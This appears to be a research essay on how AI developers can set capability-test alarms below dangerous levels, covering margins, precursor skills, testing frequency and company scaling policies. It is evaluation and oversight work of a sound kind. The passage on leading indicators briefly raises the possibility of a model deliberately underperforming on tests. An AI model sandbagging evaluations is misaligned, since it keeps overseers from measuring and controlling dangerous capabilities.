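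The latest results left even less to extrapolate from. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from its hardest exercise, a network with stronger defenses, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026). Twelve successes out of 12 imply a true success rate of at least 78%, at 95% confidence. AISI had expected the exercise to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

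Testers cannot fit a line to the log odds, because one model never succeeded and the next two always did. Counting steps is also harder here, because AISI did not plant a route into the network and so had no ready-made sequence of steps to score. Testers could use broader milestones, such as how much of the network the model controls, but they would have to choose them before knowing which route a model will take.

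## Setting the alarm below the dangerous level

Success counts help only if the model sometimes succeeds, and projecting them forward requires the developer to assume how the ability will grow. People who prefer pass-fail tests can instead keep the test and lower the success rate that triggers the alarm. If success in half of all attempts is dangerous, the developer can sound the alarm at one success in 20 and build safeguards while models improve toward the dangerous level. An alarm level deliberately set below the capability threshold is called a buffered threshold. Its alarm means that a model has come within a certain distance of the dangerous level rather than reached it.

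Setting the alarm below the dangerous level is probably the best way for acceptance testing to address late alarms. The company still fixes the rule in advance, an auditor can check it, a single success decides the result, and nobody has to fit a curve. But the alarm is early enough only if models take long enough to get from the alarm level to the dangerous one.

### How much time a margin buys

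Call the distance between the alarm level and the capability threshold the margin. At a steady rate of progress, models need a time of margin ÷ rate to cover it. The developer doesn't get all of that time. A model may pass the alarm level the day after a test, in which case nobody finds out until the next one. And if testers get less out of a model than skilled users could, they see each level of ability some months after it has really appeared. So

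guaranteed lead time = (margin ÷ rate of progress) − testing interval − elicitation delay.

The margin and the rate of progress need a common unit. Log odds work well in the running example because they rise by a steady 0.40 a month and reach zero at the capability threshold. Safeguards take six months and tests come every three, so with perfect elicitation the margin has to cover nine months of progress, or 0.40 × 9 = 3.6. This puts the alarm at log odds of −3.6, a success rate of 2.7%. If testers could reach only half the odds that skilled users would, the elicitation delay would be ln 2 / 0.40 ≈ 1.7 months, and the alarm level would have to drop to about 1.3%.

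Percentage points would be a poor unit for the margin. Lowering the alarm level from 50% to 40% makes the alarm go off one month earlier, while lowering it from 5% to 1% makes it go off four months earlier.

The formula also assumes that the test measures the success rate exactly, which isn't possible with only 20 attempts. The lowest available alarm level is one success in 20 attempts. The table gives the chance that each model is the first to trigger this alarm, at the original pace and at double the pace, where the odds rise 11-fold each quarter.

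| Months before the threshold | First alarm, original pace | First alarm, double pace |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 15% | under 1% |
| 9 | 35% | 1% |
| 6 | 41% | 15% |
| 3 | 9% | 69% |
| 0 | under 1% | 15% |

At the original pace, the alarm sounds at least six months before the crossing in about 91% of cases. The same test with a cutoff of 10 successes almost never gave any warning, so lowering the cutoff works. At double the pace, the alarm sounds that early in only about 16% of cases, and the most likely lead time is three months, half of what the safeguards need.

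A model that succeeds in 8.3% of attempts triggers the same alarm whether it is six months from the threshold, at the original pace of progress, or three months from it, at double that pace. To choose a margin that gives enough warning at the faster pace, the developer would have to know that pace beforehand, and earlier "not found" verdicts don't reveal it. Success counts would help somewhat, but they show only the pace so far, which may differ from the pace at which later models cross the margin.

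If progress is fast enough, lowering the alarm threshold on the same task gives no earlier warning. In AISI's hardest cyber exercise, one model failed every attempt and the next succeeded every time, so an alarm set at the first success would have gone off at the same model as one set at a 50% success rate.

### Narrow-limit gauging

Factories have long used the same method. A go/no-go gauge checks whether a part fits, without measuring its size. In narrow-limit gauging, the inspector uses a gauge tighter than the specification, so parts begin to fail while they are still within specification. This exposes a drift in production before there are many defects. The statistician W. L. Stevens wrote about control by gauging in 1948, and Ellis Ott and August Mundel wrote about narrow limits in 1954.

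A pass-fail test can detect drift more often if its gauge is set below the dangerous level. Suppose the temperatures of the devices that must stay below 60 °C follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.33 °C. If the average drifts from 50 °C to 53.3 °C, the share of defective devices rises from 0.1% to 2.3%. Two inspectors each sample ten devices and record only whether each one exceeds a set temperature. The first reacts to any device above 60 °C and would notice the drift 21% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 1%. The second sets the gauge one standard deviation lower, at 56.7 °C, and reacts if at least two devices exceed it. This inspector would notice the drift 49% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 2%.

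The inspector knows to set the gauge at 56.7 °C only because someone earlier recorded actual temperatures, measured the spread of the process, and found it stable. Once a factory knows the spread, it can go back to pass-fail tests for as long as the process stays the same. AI developers would need to know how fast the dangerous ability grows, but they change the process with every model.

### How developers have written their margins

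In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) aimed to set its alarms a factor of six below the level of concern, measured in effective compute. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training a model would have taken without any improvements in method. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and also every three months.

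Suppose effective compute grows ninefold a year, a rate that Anthropic later used as an illustration. By the formula, a sixfold margin would then last about ten months, and quarterly tests would leave almost seven. But effective compute doesn't grow evenly through the year. A large training run can increase it fourfold between two quarterly tests, and a model that crossed the alarm level just after one test would then have only a factor of 6 / 4 = 1.5 left at the next. That would last about two months at the average pace, and much less during a training run. Anthropic wanted the margin to let training continue safely during the tests. It didn't expect the margin to cover the response time as well, and would pause if safeguards weren't ready when the alarm came.

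The larger difficulty was that the alarm was measured in tasks passed and the margin in effective compute. For the ability to act autonomously, the alarm depended on tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, on the grounds that a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved easily. The alarm went off if the model passed at least half of the tasks. Anthropic chose this low bar to implement the margin, but it published no conversion from tasks passed to effective compute. It could therefore only guess whether a model that passed half of them was a factor of six short of danger, or two, or fifty. The policy provided only for an alarm that proved too early, in which case Anthropic would construct new tests and revise the policy before it resumed training.

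Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure a year later because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the margin should be, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). From October 2024 it instead required an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each capability threshold, with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change the model's performance. In the same revision, Anthropic replaced the alarm for autonomy with a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation, but would no longer automatically require stronger safeguards, because Anthropic had come to believe that abilities at that level didn't call for them.

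The July 2026 version sets no numerical margin for any threshold. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed, and asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe. It suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible for automated AI research, but doesn't define any. The threshold for automated AI research is met when the company either observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, so a forecast can trigger it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic declared this threshold met in November 2026 based on expected future models. Such a forecast can give warning without a margin, but outsiders can't check it as they can check a count of passed tasks.

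Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened over successive versions, and warned that outsiders can't tell a weakened commitment from a sensible correction unless the company publishes a changelog and explains its reasons. Anthropic did both, and its reason for dropping the sixfold figure was sound, since it had no way to measure the distance it had promised.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, planned tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The alarm, which the company later called an alert threshold, was to sound when a model might reach the capability threshold before the next round of tests. This rule ties the margin to the rate of progress, as the formula requires, but it allows only for the time between tests. If a model would reach the threshold one day before the next test, the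 alarm could give about three months' warning, which is three months too little for a developer that needs six months to respond. Google also promised an "adequate safety buffer" without giving its size.

METR has argued most directly for a common unit. Its 2024 protocol scores models on an evenly spaced task-length scale, partly so that developers can state their safety buffers in the same units. The protocol sorts tasks into levels, each with tasks four times as long as the level below. It averages the model's success rates within each level, adds up the averages, and converts the sum, L, to a task length of 4^L minutes. A margin of two levels therefore always means tasks one-sixteenth as long as those at the danger level. Before comparing the score with the threshold, the evaluator adjusts it for the gains that more training or better elicitation could bring, the same corrections used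 in the lead-time formula.

METR acknowledged that its scale had weaknesses. Nobody had shown by experiment that the score rises smoothly with effective compute, and the time a task takes a human is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. METR also couldn't yet defend any particular mapping from scores to danger, so for the time being it relied on its one-hour limit, a generous margin chosen by judgment.

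In its *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies behind the leading edge, METR asks each company to publish two scores for each hazard: an early warning score, below which the company is confident that a model isn't dangerous, and a best estimate of the score that a dangerous model would get. The difference between them is the margin. METR also asks for forecasts of how much training compute a model would need to exceed the early warning scores. To help companies set those scores, METR gives reference results, such as 79% for human experts and 57% for GPT-4o on a test about laboratory protocols, but it leaves the scores themselves for each company to fill in.

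### The first success as a shared alarm

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) proposed minimum alarm levels for every company. A model reaches the lowest level for cyberattacks, and needs stronger safeguards, if it completes AISI's 32-step exercise "The Last Ones" at a rate distinguishable from zero with a budget of 100 million tokens. They chose a yes-or-no rule because no model before 2026 had completed the exercise, and because a company would find it harder to dispute the line between no completions and some than a cutoff such as 5%, which somebody would have to justify.

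The proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, which is meant to keep the alarm from depending on one lucky run. But a single success meets this requirement, because the lower end of the exact interval that the paper specifies is zero only when no run succeeds. In ten runs, a model with a true success rate of 6.7% would trigger the alarm half the time.

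This alarm would have given very little warning. The paper lists no completions in ten runs for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and six in ten for Mythos Preview, released in April. The first published result for Mythos Preview was three in ten, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 65% for its success rate. If the capability threshold were a 50% success rate, as in the running example, Mythos Preview might already have passed it when it set off the alarm.

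Anterola and colleagues also propose higher levels, for finding vulnerabilities without human help and for complete attacks on hardened targets, so a lower alarm could in principle warn that a higher level is approaching. But they point out that the abilities involved don't advance together. By one outside analysis, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, while its advantage in finding vulnerabilities was less clear. The time between levels could therefore vary a lot between models, so it can't serve as a margin of known size.

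For biological weapons they decline to set an operational level, because no existing test combines coverage of the whole process, room for higher scores and validation across companies. The results they collect show that a margin would mean little here. In Anthropic's trials, help from Opus 4 improved people's protocol scores by a factor of 1.82, and help from Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Opus 4.6 was then slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so the true factor for Opus 4.5 may have been above 2 or well below it.

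The paper has a numerical scale only for automated AI research, an index that combines many benchmarks. The alarm sounds when a company's progress has run at five times its earlier trend for at least three months. By then, the company has made 15 months' worth of progress at the old pace. The paper calls this rule conservative, meaning that it rarely gives false alarms and every company could accept it. Anthropic also called its 2023 alarms conservative, but meant that they would sound early.

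### Is a generous margin enough?

A defender of pass-fail tests can accept most of this and still deny that a scale is needed. Engineers often build in a large safety factor when they can't calculate a load exactly. Similarly, an AI developer could measure how many months passed on each earlier task between a model's first success and reliable success, and use the shortest period to set the next alarm. This requires only the dates of two pass-fail results for each task and no theory of how abilities grow.

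The reply is good and might be sufficient in a slowly changing field, but its reliability depends on the number of earlier cases. If the next ability is drawn from the same range as *n* earlier ones, the chance that it will develop faster than all of them is 1 in *n* + 1. With four earlier cases, the chance is 20%. The developer would need 19 to reduce it to 5%, and few dangerous abilities have gone from a first success to reliable success.

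The next ability also has to come from the same range, and the pace of AI progress has changed. Using Anthropic's version of the index, Anterola and colleagues calculated that the company's models gained about 44 points a year between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, 2.7 times as fast as the 16 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the odds in the running example sped up by the same factor, the margin of 3.6 that had guaranteed six months would guarantee less than two weeks.

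The developer can make the margin even larger, but the alarm may then come earlier than necessary. Guaranteeing six months' warning at double the original pace requires a margin of 0.80 × 9 = 7.2. The alarm level is then a success rate of about 1 in 1,340, and testers would need thousands of attempts to detect a rate that low reliably. If progress stayed at the original pace, the alarm would come 15 to 18 months before the crossing, and the safeguards would be ready at least nine months before anyone needed them.

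Other early alarms would go off without a crossing. A company whose models have stalled at a success rate of 0.8% has a 48% chance of at least one success, which would set off the alarm, in a year of quarterly tests with 20 attempts each. An outsider who had thought stagnation and steady progress equally likely would still put the chance of stagnation at about one third after the alarm. A company that has spent six months on safeguards it has not yet needed will probably want to raise the alarm level, and without a scale it can't show whether the old level was too low or the danger was slow to arrive. Anthropic demoted its autonomy alarm to a checkpoint, which suggests that such disagreements tend to end with a weaker alarm.

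Early alarms are much less of a burden if the first response takes little effort. In METR's template, when a model passes one of the low levels, the developer runs more thorough tests, and the more demanding safeguards depend on the results. This makes a generous margin practical, but the extra testing uses some of the time available to respond. The developer gains little from the early alarm if the thorough tests look for the dangerous capability itself and are negative until the model crosses the dangerous threshold.

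A developer could also set several alarm levels on one task and note when models reach each one. Suppose the levels are success rates of 2.7% and 8.3%, and the testers make enough attempts to measure both well. At the original pace, models reach the two levels one quarter apart. At double the pace, a single model reaches both at once, so the developer learns that the margin is shrinking faster than planned. Two levels on a known scale are a coarse graded measure, and more levels would make it finer. But the model that reveals the faster pace appears only three months before models reach the dangerous level, too late to start safeguards that take six months.

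## Testing for precursor skills

When the alarm level is far below the capability threshold, models that reach it succeed at the dangerous task so rarely that testers may need thousands of attempts to notice. Testers can avoid this problem by using an easier task. If the dangerous capability depends on a simpler ability that models acquire first, called a precursor skill, they can look for that skill and treat its appearance as the warning.

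In the running example, suppose that a model's odds of success at a precursor skill P are always 36 times its odds at the dangerous task. The model that appears nine months before the threshold is crossed then succeeds at P half the time. Testers give every model 20 attempts at P and raise an alarm if it succeeds at least 10 times. The alarm means only that the model has P. It goes off nine months before the crossing in 59% of cases and six months before in almost all the others, so the safeguards would be ready in time. When testers used the same number of attempts and the same cutoff on the dangerous task, they got almost no warning.

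This depends entirely on the factor of 36. If the odds at P were only 3.3 times as high as at the dangerous task, the alarm would come three months before the crossing or on the day itself, and the results on P would not reveal the difference.

### Ruling danger out and announcing it

If a dangerous capability requires a precursor skill, a model without that skill can't have the capability. But a model with the skill may still lack the capability, just as most people who can swim can't swim the English Channel.

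Suppose that 10 of every 100 models have the dangerous capability and 60 have the precursor skill P, including all 10 with the capability. None of the 40 models that fail a test for P has the capability. Ten of the 60 that pass have it, so a pass raises the chance that a model has the capability only from 10% to 17%. The increase is smaller when P is more common.

When P is one of the steps in the dangerous task, a failed test also puts an upper limit on the model's success rate at the whole task, because a model can't complete the task more often than it completes any one step. If it manages P in at most 5 of 20 attempts, testers can be 95% confident that it would succeed at P, and therefore at the dangerous task, less than half the time. They can learn this without running the dangerous task, which matters most in biology, where a full test would mean making a weapon.

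The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI companies, describes this kind of testing as common industry practice and calls it "bottleneck assessment". Experts identify what currently stops people from causing severe harm, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skills, and testers check whether a model would remove that obstacle. If the model fails to remove even one bottleneck, that can be enough to conclude that the risk is low. If it would remove them all, the developer may add precautionary safeguards or move on to simulating the whole threat.

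Failing a test for a precursor skill shows that a model isn't dangerous now, but the developer may still need to start building safeguards. Whether the developer can wait depends on how long models take to get from the precursor skill to the dangerous capability. If that takes three months and building safeguards takes six, the work has to start before any model has the precursor skill.

### When the precursor misleads

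The Frontier Model Forum lists several ways a model can fail a bottleneck test and still be dangerous. Experts may have picked the wrong bottleneck, so a model that is bad at inventing new biological threats could still help an attacker in some other way. Better tools released later may let the same model pass. An attacker may also combine a model that generates good ideas with another that is good at carrying them out. Attackers can also learn the missing skill themselves or hire someone who has it.

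Such exceptions quickly weaken the argument. Suppose 2 of the 10 dangerous models above lack P, while 60 of the 100 models still have it. Then 2 of the 40 models that fail the test are dangerous, so a failed test halves the risk from 10% to 5%.

A precursor can also appear far too early to be a useful warning. Once models have P, their successors will normally have it too, so the test raises an alarm for every new model. The tenth alarm adds practically no information. The developer then has to maintain safeguards indefinitely or start ignoring the alarm.

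Nobody knows how long the gap between a precursor skill and a dangerous capability is until at least one model has developed both. Estimating it from an earlier pair of skills is as risky as setting a margin from earlier tasks.

### Virology questions and laboratory work

The best-documented precursor test for biological weapons is the Virology Capabilities Test. It covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virology experts developed and reviewed the questions, and 172 of the 279 in the full set require images. Test takers must pick out all the correct statements from a list of four to ten, so guessing rarely works. Experts average about 22%, even when they have 15 to 30 minutes per question and can use any resource except AI models and colleagues.

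The test fits an argument in Anthropic's 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's lower biological threshold, CB-1, concerns significant help to people with a basic technical background who want to make and use a known type of weapon. Anthropic reasons that a model can't give such help unless it can bring together published knowledge and guide people as a typical expert would. A model that scores well below virologists presumably can't do that, so Anthropic treats a score at or above the expert average as notable.

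METR (2026) recounts that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Until about then, companies could cite scores below expert level to help rule out risk. After that, the benchmark could no longer help rule out risk, and it couldn't establish risk either, because nobody knew how much a model that outscored experts would help a novice in a laboratory.

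Two studies from 2025 tried to find out, and their results suggest different answers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices with only the internet and 22.2% for experts. Only ten people worked on the written tests, but each alternated between working with and without models, and the difference in scores is large.

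*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week laboratory study in which 153 novices worked without human guidance on harmless tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them could use the leading models of the time with the safety filters off, and the rest had only the internet. The core sequence of tasks was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. It was completed by 5.2% of the novices with models and 6.6% of those with only the internet.

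So novices with a model's help had passed the precursor but showed no measurable gain on the outcome that mattered. The models may still have helped, because with so few completions the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The novices with models also got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A pooled analysis estimated that model access multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. As in the cyber exercises, partial progress provided information that the pass-fail result did not.

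*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) goes back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to explain why the precursor failed to carry over. In the DNA assembly task, it finds that many participants went wrong at a purely computational step, choosing the right DNA fragments and the right method of joining them before touching any equipment. Many people had first attributed the failure to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that comes from doing the work by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials, but many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right fragments and the right method. Twelve of those (41%) succeeded, a respectable rate for beginners.

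That suggests there was a second bottleneck, in working with DNA sequences, which the virology questions had not covered well. The study by Zhang and colleagues contains a hint of the same thing. Of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models scored below the experts only on molecular biology, at 25.3% against 32.5%. The best model scored 49.2% on that test by itself. A developer would therefore have recorded a pass by testing only the model, but a fail by testing a novice using it. CB-1 concerns help to people, so testing novices seems closer to what matters, although they will probably get better at using models.

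Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. The remaining barrier would then be manual skill, which may not take long to learn. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) sort laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Manual techniques such as pipetting take days with supervision and weeks without it, whereas diagnosing undocumented failures takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. If they are right, a model's inability to teach manual skills does little to rule out misuse, because a determined novice can practice.

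The table compares the precursor scores with more direct evidence of dangerous capability. The last two rows come from a trial in which Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus, with a model's help. Graders checked for 18 possible errors, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 errors would be notable.

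| Period | Virology Capabilities Test | Closer to the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | o3 outscores 94% of virologists | No large laboratory trial yet |
| Mid-2025 | Novices with models 27.7%, without 5.1% | 5.2% of novices with models complete the core laboratory work, 6.6% without |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 scores 48.3% | 6.6 critical errors per protocol |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview scores 57.4% | 4.3 critical errors per protocol |

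The precursor alarm is on in every row, so it shows no change. The right-hand column does show changes, but each entry comes from a slow and expensive study. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and the companies released four new frontier models while it ran. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year to check what scores on cheaper benchmarks mean.

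By June 2026, more than a year after o3 outscored the virologists on troubleshooting questions, Anthropic was treating its Mythos 5 model as having CB-1 capability. That interval isn't a reliable measure of the gap between answering such questions and posing a real danger, because Anthropic hasn't observed a novice making a weapon with a model's help, and no responsible tester will arrange for one to try. Anthropic had also switched on safeguards in 2025 while still unsure whether they were necessary. The gap may have been a few months, or it may not have closed yet.

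### Short software tasks

For autonomous work and AI research, short tasks are the natural precursors to long ones. A project that lasts weeks consists of smaller pieces, so a model that can't do an hour's programming presumably can't run the project. METR used task length in this way to rule out danger, with a limit of one hour, while Anthropic used it in its 2023 alarm for autonomy to warn of danger.

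How soon models progress from short tasks to long ones depends heavily on whether they repair their mistakes. Suppose that a week-long project consists of 40 one-hour tasks and that a single mistake ruins it. To complete half of such projects, a model must succeed at 98.3% of the one-hour tasks. At the running example's pace of progress, models take about ten months to improve from a 50% success rate to that level. Now suppose that models notice and repair nine out of ten mistakes. They then need a success rate of only 83% on the one-hour tasks, which they reach in four months. A test of one-hour tasks gives its warning at the same time in both cases, but leaves enough time for six months of work on safeguards only if mistakes go unrepaired.

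The necessary-condition argument also has a weakness here. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling in the rate of progress, and a model may not need to handle long projects to cause that, because people can do the long-range planning. If researchers spend half their time on short tasks and a model does those tasks almost instantly, they work twice as fast, provided that nothing else, such as computing power, holds them up.

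In its 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold and was "not close to substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers. In November, Anthropic declared that the threshold was met. The two judgments are consistent because the second concerned expected future models, but a developer who had taken the first as a reason to wait would have had very little time to prepare.

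Software tasks have a major advantage over virology because testers can safely run the longer tasks too. They can measure how much time passes between the first model that handles one-hour tasks, the first that handles four-hour tasks, and the first that handles sixteen-hour tasks. They still have to guess the gap between the last of these models and the first dangerous one.

### Warning levels between the precursor and the danger

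When a developer defines a threshold by its end state, one missing precursor skill is enough to conclude that a model hasn't crossed it, but concluding that it has requires evidence about every step towards that end state. In biology, most of that evidence can't be obtained, so developers tend to conclude that the threshold hasn't been crossed, even when everyone involved is honest.

Anthropic's higher biological threshold, CB-2, for example, concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 fell short of this threshold, but called that "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It again found, with some uncertainty, that the later Mythos 5.1 fell short. That finding rests largely on the model's inability to replace rare expert talent, which the company regards as the limiting factor. MCNAIR, which reviewed the published evidence from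 outside, points out that the assessment depends heavily on evaluations that people have to run, which developers can't easily repeat for every model.

A proposal from 2026 would keep such thresholds as red lines and add intermediate warning levels below them, each tied to a bottleneck that a model removes. Developers would choose triggers they can measure, such as how quickly people finish a task with the model's help or how much of the model's work an expert has to correct. They would commit in advance to a safeguard for each level. Partial evidence would then lead to a partial response, and a company that didn't want to respond would have to explain why.

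*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) had already suggested dividing dangerous capabilities into precursors and sorting these into zones by their distance from a red line. Developers would tell government AI safety institutes about each precursor as soon as they found it, before releasing the model. The institutes would protect the information more strictly as models moved closer to the line.

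Both proposals use a series of pass-fail tests, which together form a coarse graded measure, as several alarm levels on one task do. If the precursors run from easy to hard and models acquire them in that order, the number of tests a model has passed indicates roughly how far it has progressed, and the dates of the passes indicate how fast models are progressing. In the running example, five precursors spaced 3.3-fold apart in odds would give about one new pass every quarter, or two if the pace doubled. Testers would see this with 20 attempts per precursor, because there would always be a precursor on which models succeed about half the time.

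Anthropic used a small ladder of this kind when it asked experts to grade the help they got from Mythos Preview. A grade of 0 meant nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches, 1 a junior specialist's summary, 2 specific help that saves an expert meaningful time, 3 the guidance of a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 the rare insight of a world-leading one. A median of 2 counted as a meaningful signal for CB-1. For CB-2, at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, had to give a 4. The median was 2, two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4. These results are considerably more informative than "CB-2 not crossed". If the same experts graded every new model, their grades would start to rise long before anyone gave a 4.

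A ladder of tests works as a scale only if models pass the tests in order. If one model passes the third and fifth tests and another passes the second and fourth, their totals are equal but mean different things. The steps may also be uneven, so that models take two years over one and two months over the next. Someone also has to decide where the dangerous capability belongs on the ladder, and if nobody can test it, that decision is a matter of judgment.

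Developers can track graded results during training. The Frontier Model Forum describes "leading indicators", quick automated tests that some companies run for this purpose. A jump in a risky area prompts closer testing and perhaps tighter security, while an unexpectedly low result may mean that the test is faulty or that the model is deliberately underperforming. Some developers are also trying out tasks of graduated difficulty and partial credit for hard ones. The Forum concedes that nobody can yet reliably predict how a gain on a particular benchmark will translate into real-world capability. For now, developers use the indicators mainly to spot unusual changes from one model to the next and decide which models need the slower tests.

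## Testing more often

Quick automated tests are practical to run many times a year. Running them more often shortens the delay before an alarm, but it gives advance notice only if the developer has also set the alarm to trigger below the dangerous level.

Suppose testers run a test aimed at the capability threshold itself every τ months. They find out almost immediately if a model crosses the threshold just before a test, but about τ months later if it crosses just after one. The lead time is therefore between −τ and zero, and averages −τ/2 if the crossing is equally likely at any point in the interval. Testing monthly instead of quarterly cuts the longest delay from three months to one. Constant testing would remove the delay, but testers would still get no warning before the crossing.

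When the alarm is set below the dangerous level, the guaranteed notice is the time ability takes to grow across that margin, minus the testing interval. A developer who tests more often can therefore get the same notice with the alarm closer to the dangerous level. The table shows the alarm levels that guarantee six months' notice in the running example, if ability grows continuously and elicitation is perfect.

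| Interval between tests | Alarm level | Attempts per test for a 95% chance of a success | Attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.8% | 366 | 732 |
| 3 months | 2.7% | 112 | 448 |
| 1 month | 5.7% | 51 | 612 |
| 1 week | 7.6% | 38 | 1,976 |

Of these schedules, quarterly testing requires the fewest attempts per year. The attempts per test grow roughly in proportion to e^(0.40τ), where τ is the number of months between tests, and the number of tests per year is proportional to 1/τ. The yearly total is therefore smallest when τ is about 1/0.40 = 2.5 months. If progress were twice as fast, this interval would be half as long.

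Frequent tests also raise more alarms about models that aren't improving. For the company whose models had stalled at 0.8%, monthly tests of 20 attempts would increase the yearly chance of an alarm from 48% to 86%. The company can avoid most of this problem by adding up its counts across tests, since two successes in 240 attempts indicate a success rate of at most about 3%.

### Delay from imperfect tests

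Testers can also be late because their tests miss a danger that is already there. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this problem mathematically. In the model, all dangers lie on one scale of severity, and each pass-fail test is aimed at one level. An AI system whose true level is y_t fails every test aimed above y_t, but it may pass or fail tests aimed below y_t because the tests are imperfect. The testers' estimate of the danger is the highest level that any test has detected.

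The probability that this estimate is no higher than some level ŷ is

F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from ŷ to y_t.

Here u ranges over the danger levels between ŷ and the true level y_t, and r(u) is the test sensitivity, the rate at which the tests detect danger around level u. The estimate can be as low as ŷ only if every test between ŷ and y_t misses, and the exponential is the probability of that happening. Adding or improving tests in this gap increases the integral and so lowers this probability.

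If the sensitivity has the same value k everywhere, the formula becomes exp(−k(y_t − ŷ)), and the estimate is below the true value by about 1/k on average. This shortfall is half a unit of danger with k = 2 and two units with k = 0.5. It is smaller for systems near the bottom of the scale, because the estimate can't go below zero. Dividing 1/k by the rate of progress gives the resulting delay, which reduces the lead time in the same way as poor elicitation.

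Bova and colleagues ran the model with danger rising by one unit per time step and a threshold halfway up a scale of ten. One set of tests had four times the sensitivity of the other. On average, the more sensitive set detected the crossing 0.5 steps late and the less sensitive set detected it 1.5 steps late. The less sensitive set had a just under 10% chance of never detecting the crossing.

They then sharply cut the sensitivity starting one unit above the threshold, as might happen if evaluators ran out of money for harder tests. The weaker set missed the crossing 40% of the time. Its average delay fell to 1.27 steps, but that average excludes the crossings it missed, so the drop doesn't show that the tests improved.

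When the researchers instead put most of the testing well above the threshold, the estimate fell further behind as danger grew, and the average delay rose by about one step. The testers would probably detect the crossing eventually, but with little warning beforehand.

Bova and colleagues also consider how to divide a limited budget. Testers who spend everything near the current estimate fall further behind, because they choose each new test using an estimate that is already too low. If they instead spend everything at the threshold, they can't follow the trend towards it and may cut their testing because nothing seems to be happening. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing every period's budget between tests near the frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They don't say in what proportion, and their numbers are only illustrative. They add that a late start is expensive, since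 testers must build the same tests in less time and know less about the pace of progress.

In this model, the chance of detecting a crossing is zero until it has happened, so advance warning can come only from watching the estimate rise towards the threshold. Repeating the same tests on a slightly better system does not help, because earlier results stay the same by assumption. Only tests aimed between the system's old and new capability levels provide new information, so a developer who tests every week also needs tests aimed at closely spaced levels.

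The assumption of a single scale is a strong one. An AI system that is very good at finding software flaws but poor at exploiting them has no obvious position on it, and the researchers expect the greatest risks to come from combinations of abilities. The model also assumes that tests never give false positives. The researchers found it hard to infer sensitivities from published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behavior. The formula therefore explains how delays arise, but nobody can yet use it to calculate the delay for a real set of tests.

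### Jumps between models

Frequent testing helps little if there is nothing new to test. Suppose the developer in the running example skips two releases, and the next model makes three quarters' progress at once, raising the success rate from 2.7% to 50%. No model has a success rate between 5% and 50%, so an alarm set at 5% goes off only on the day of the crossing.

Monthly tests of the old model would have found a 2.7% success rate each time. The relevant interval is the nine months between models, however often testers repeat the test. To guarantee six months' notice, the margin would have to cover 15 months of progress (9 + 6), or 0.40 × 15 = 6.0 in log odds. The alarm level would then be a success rate of about 1 in 400.

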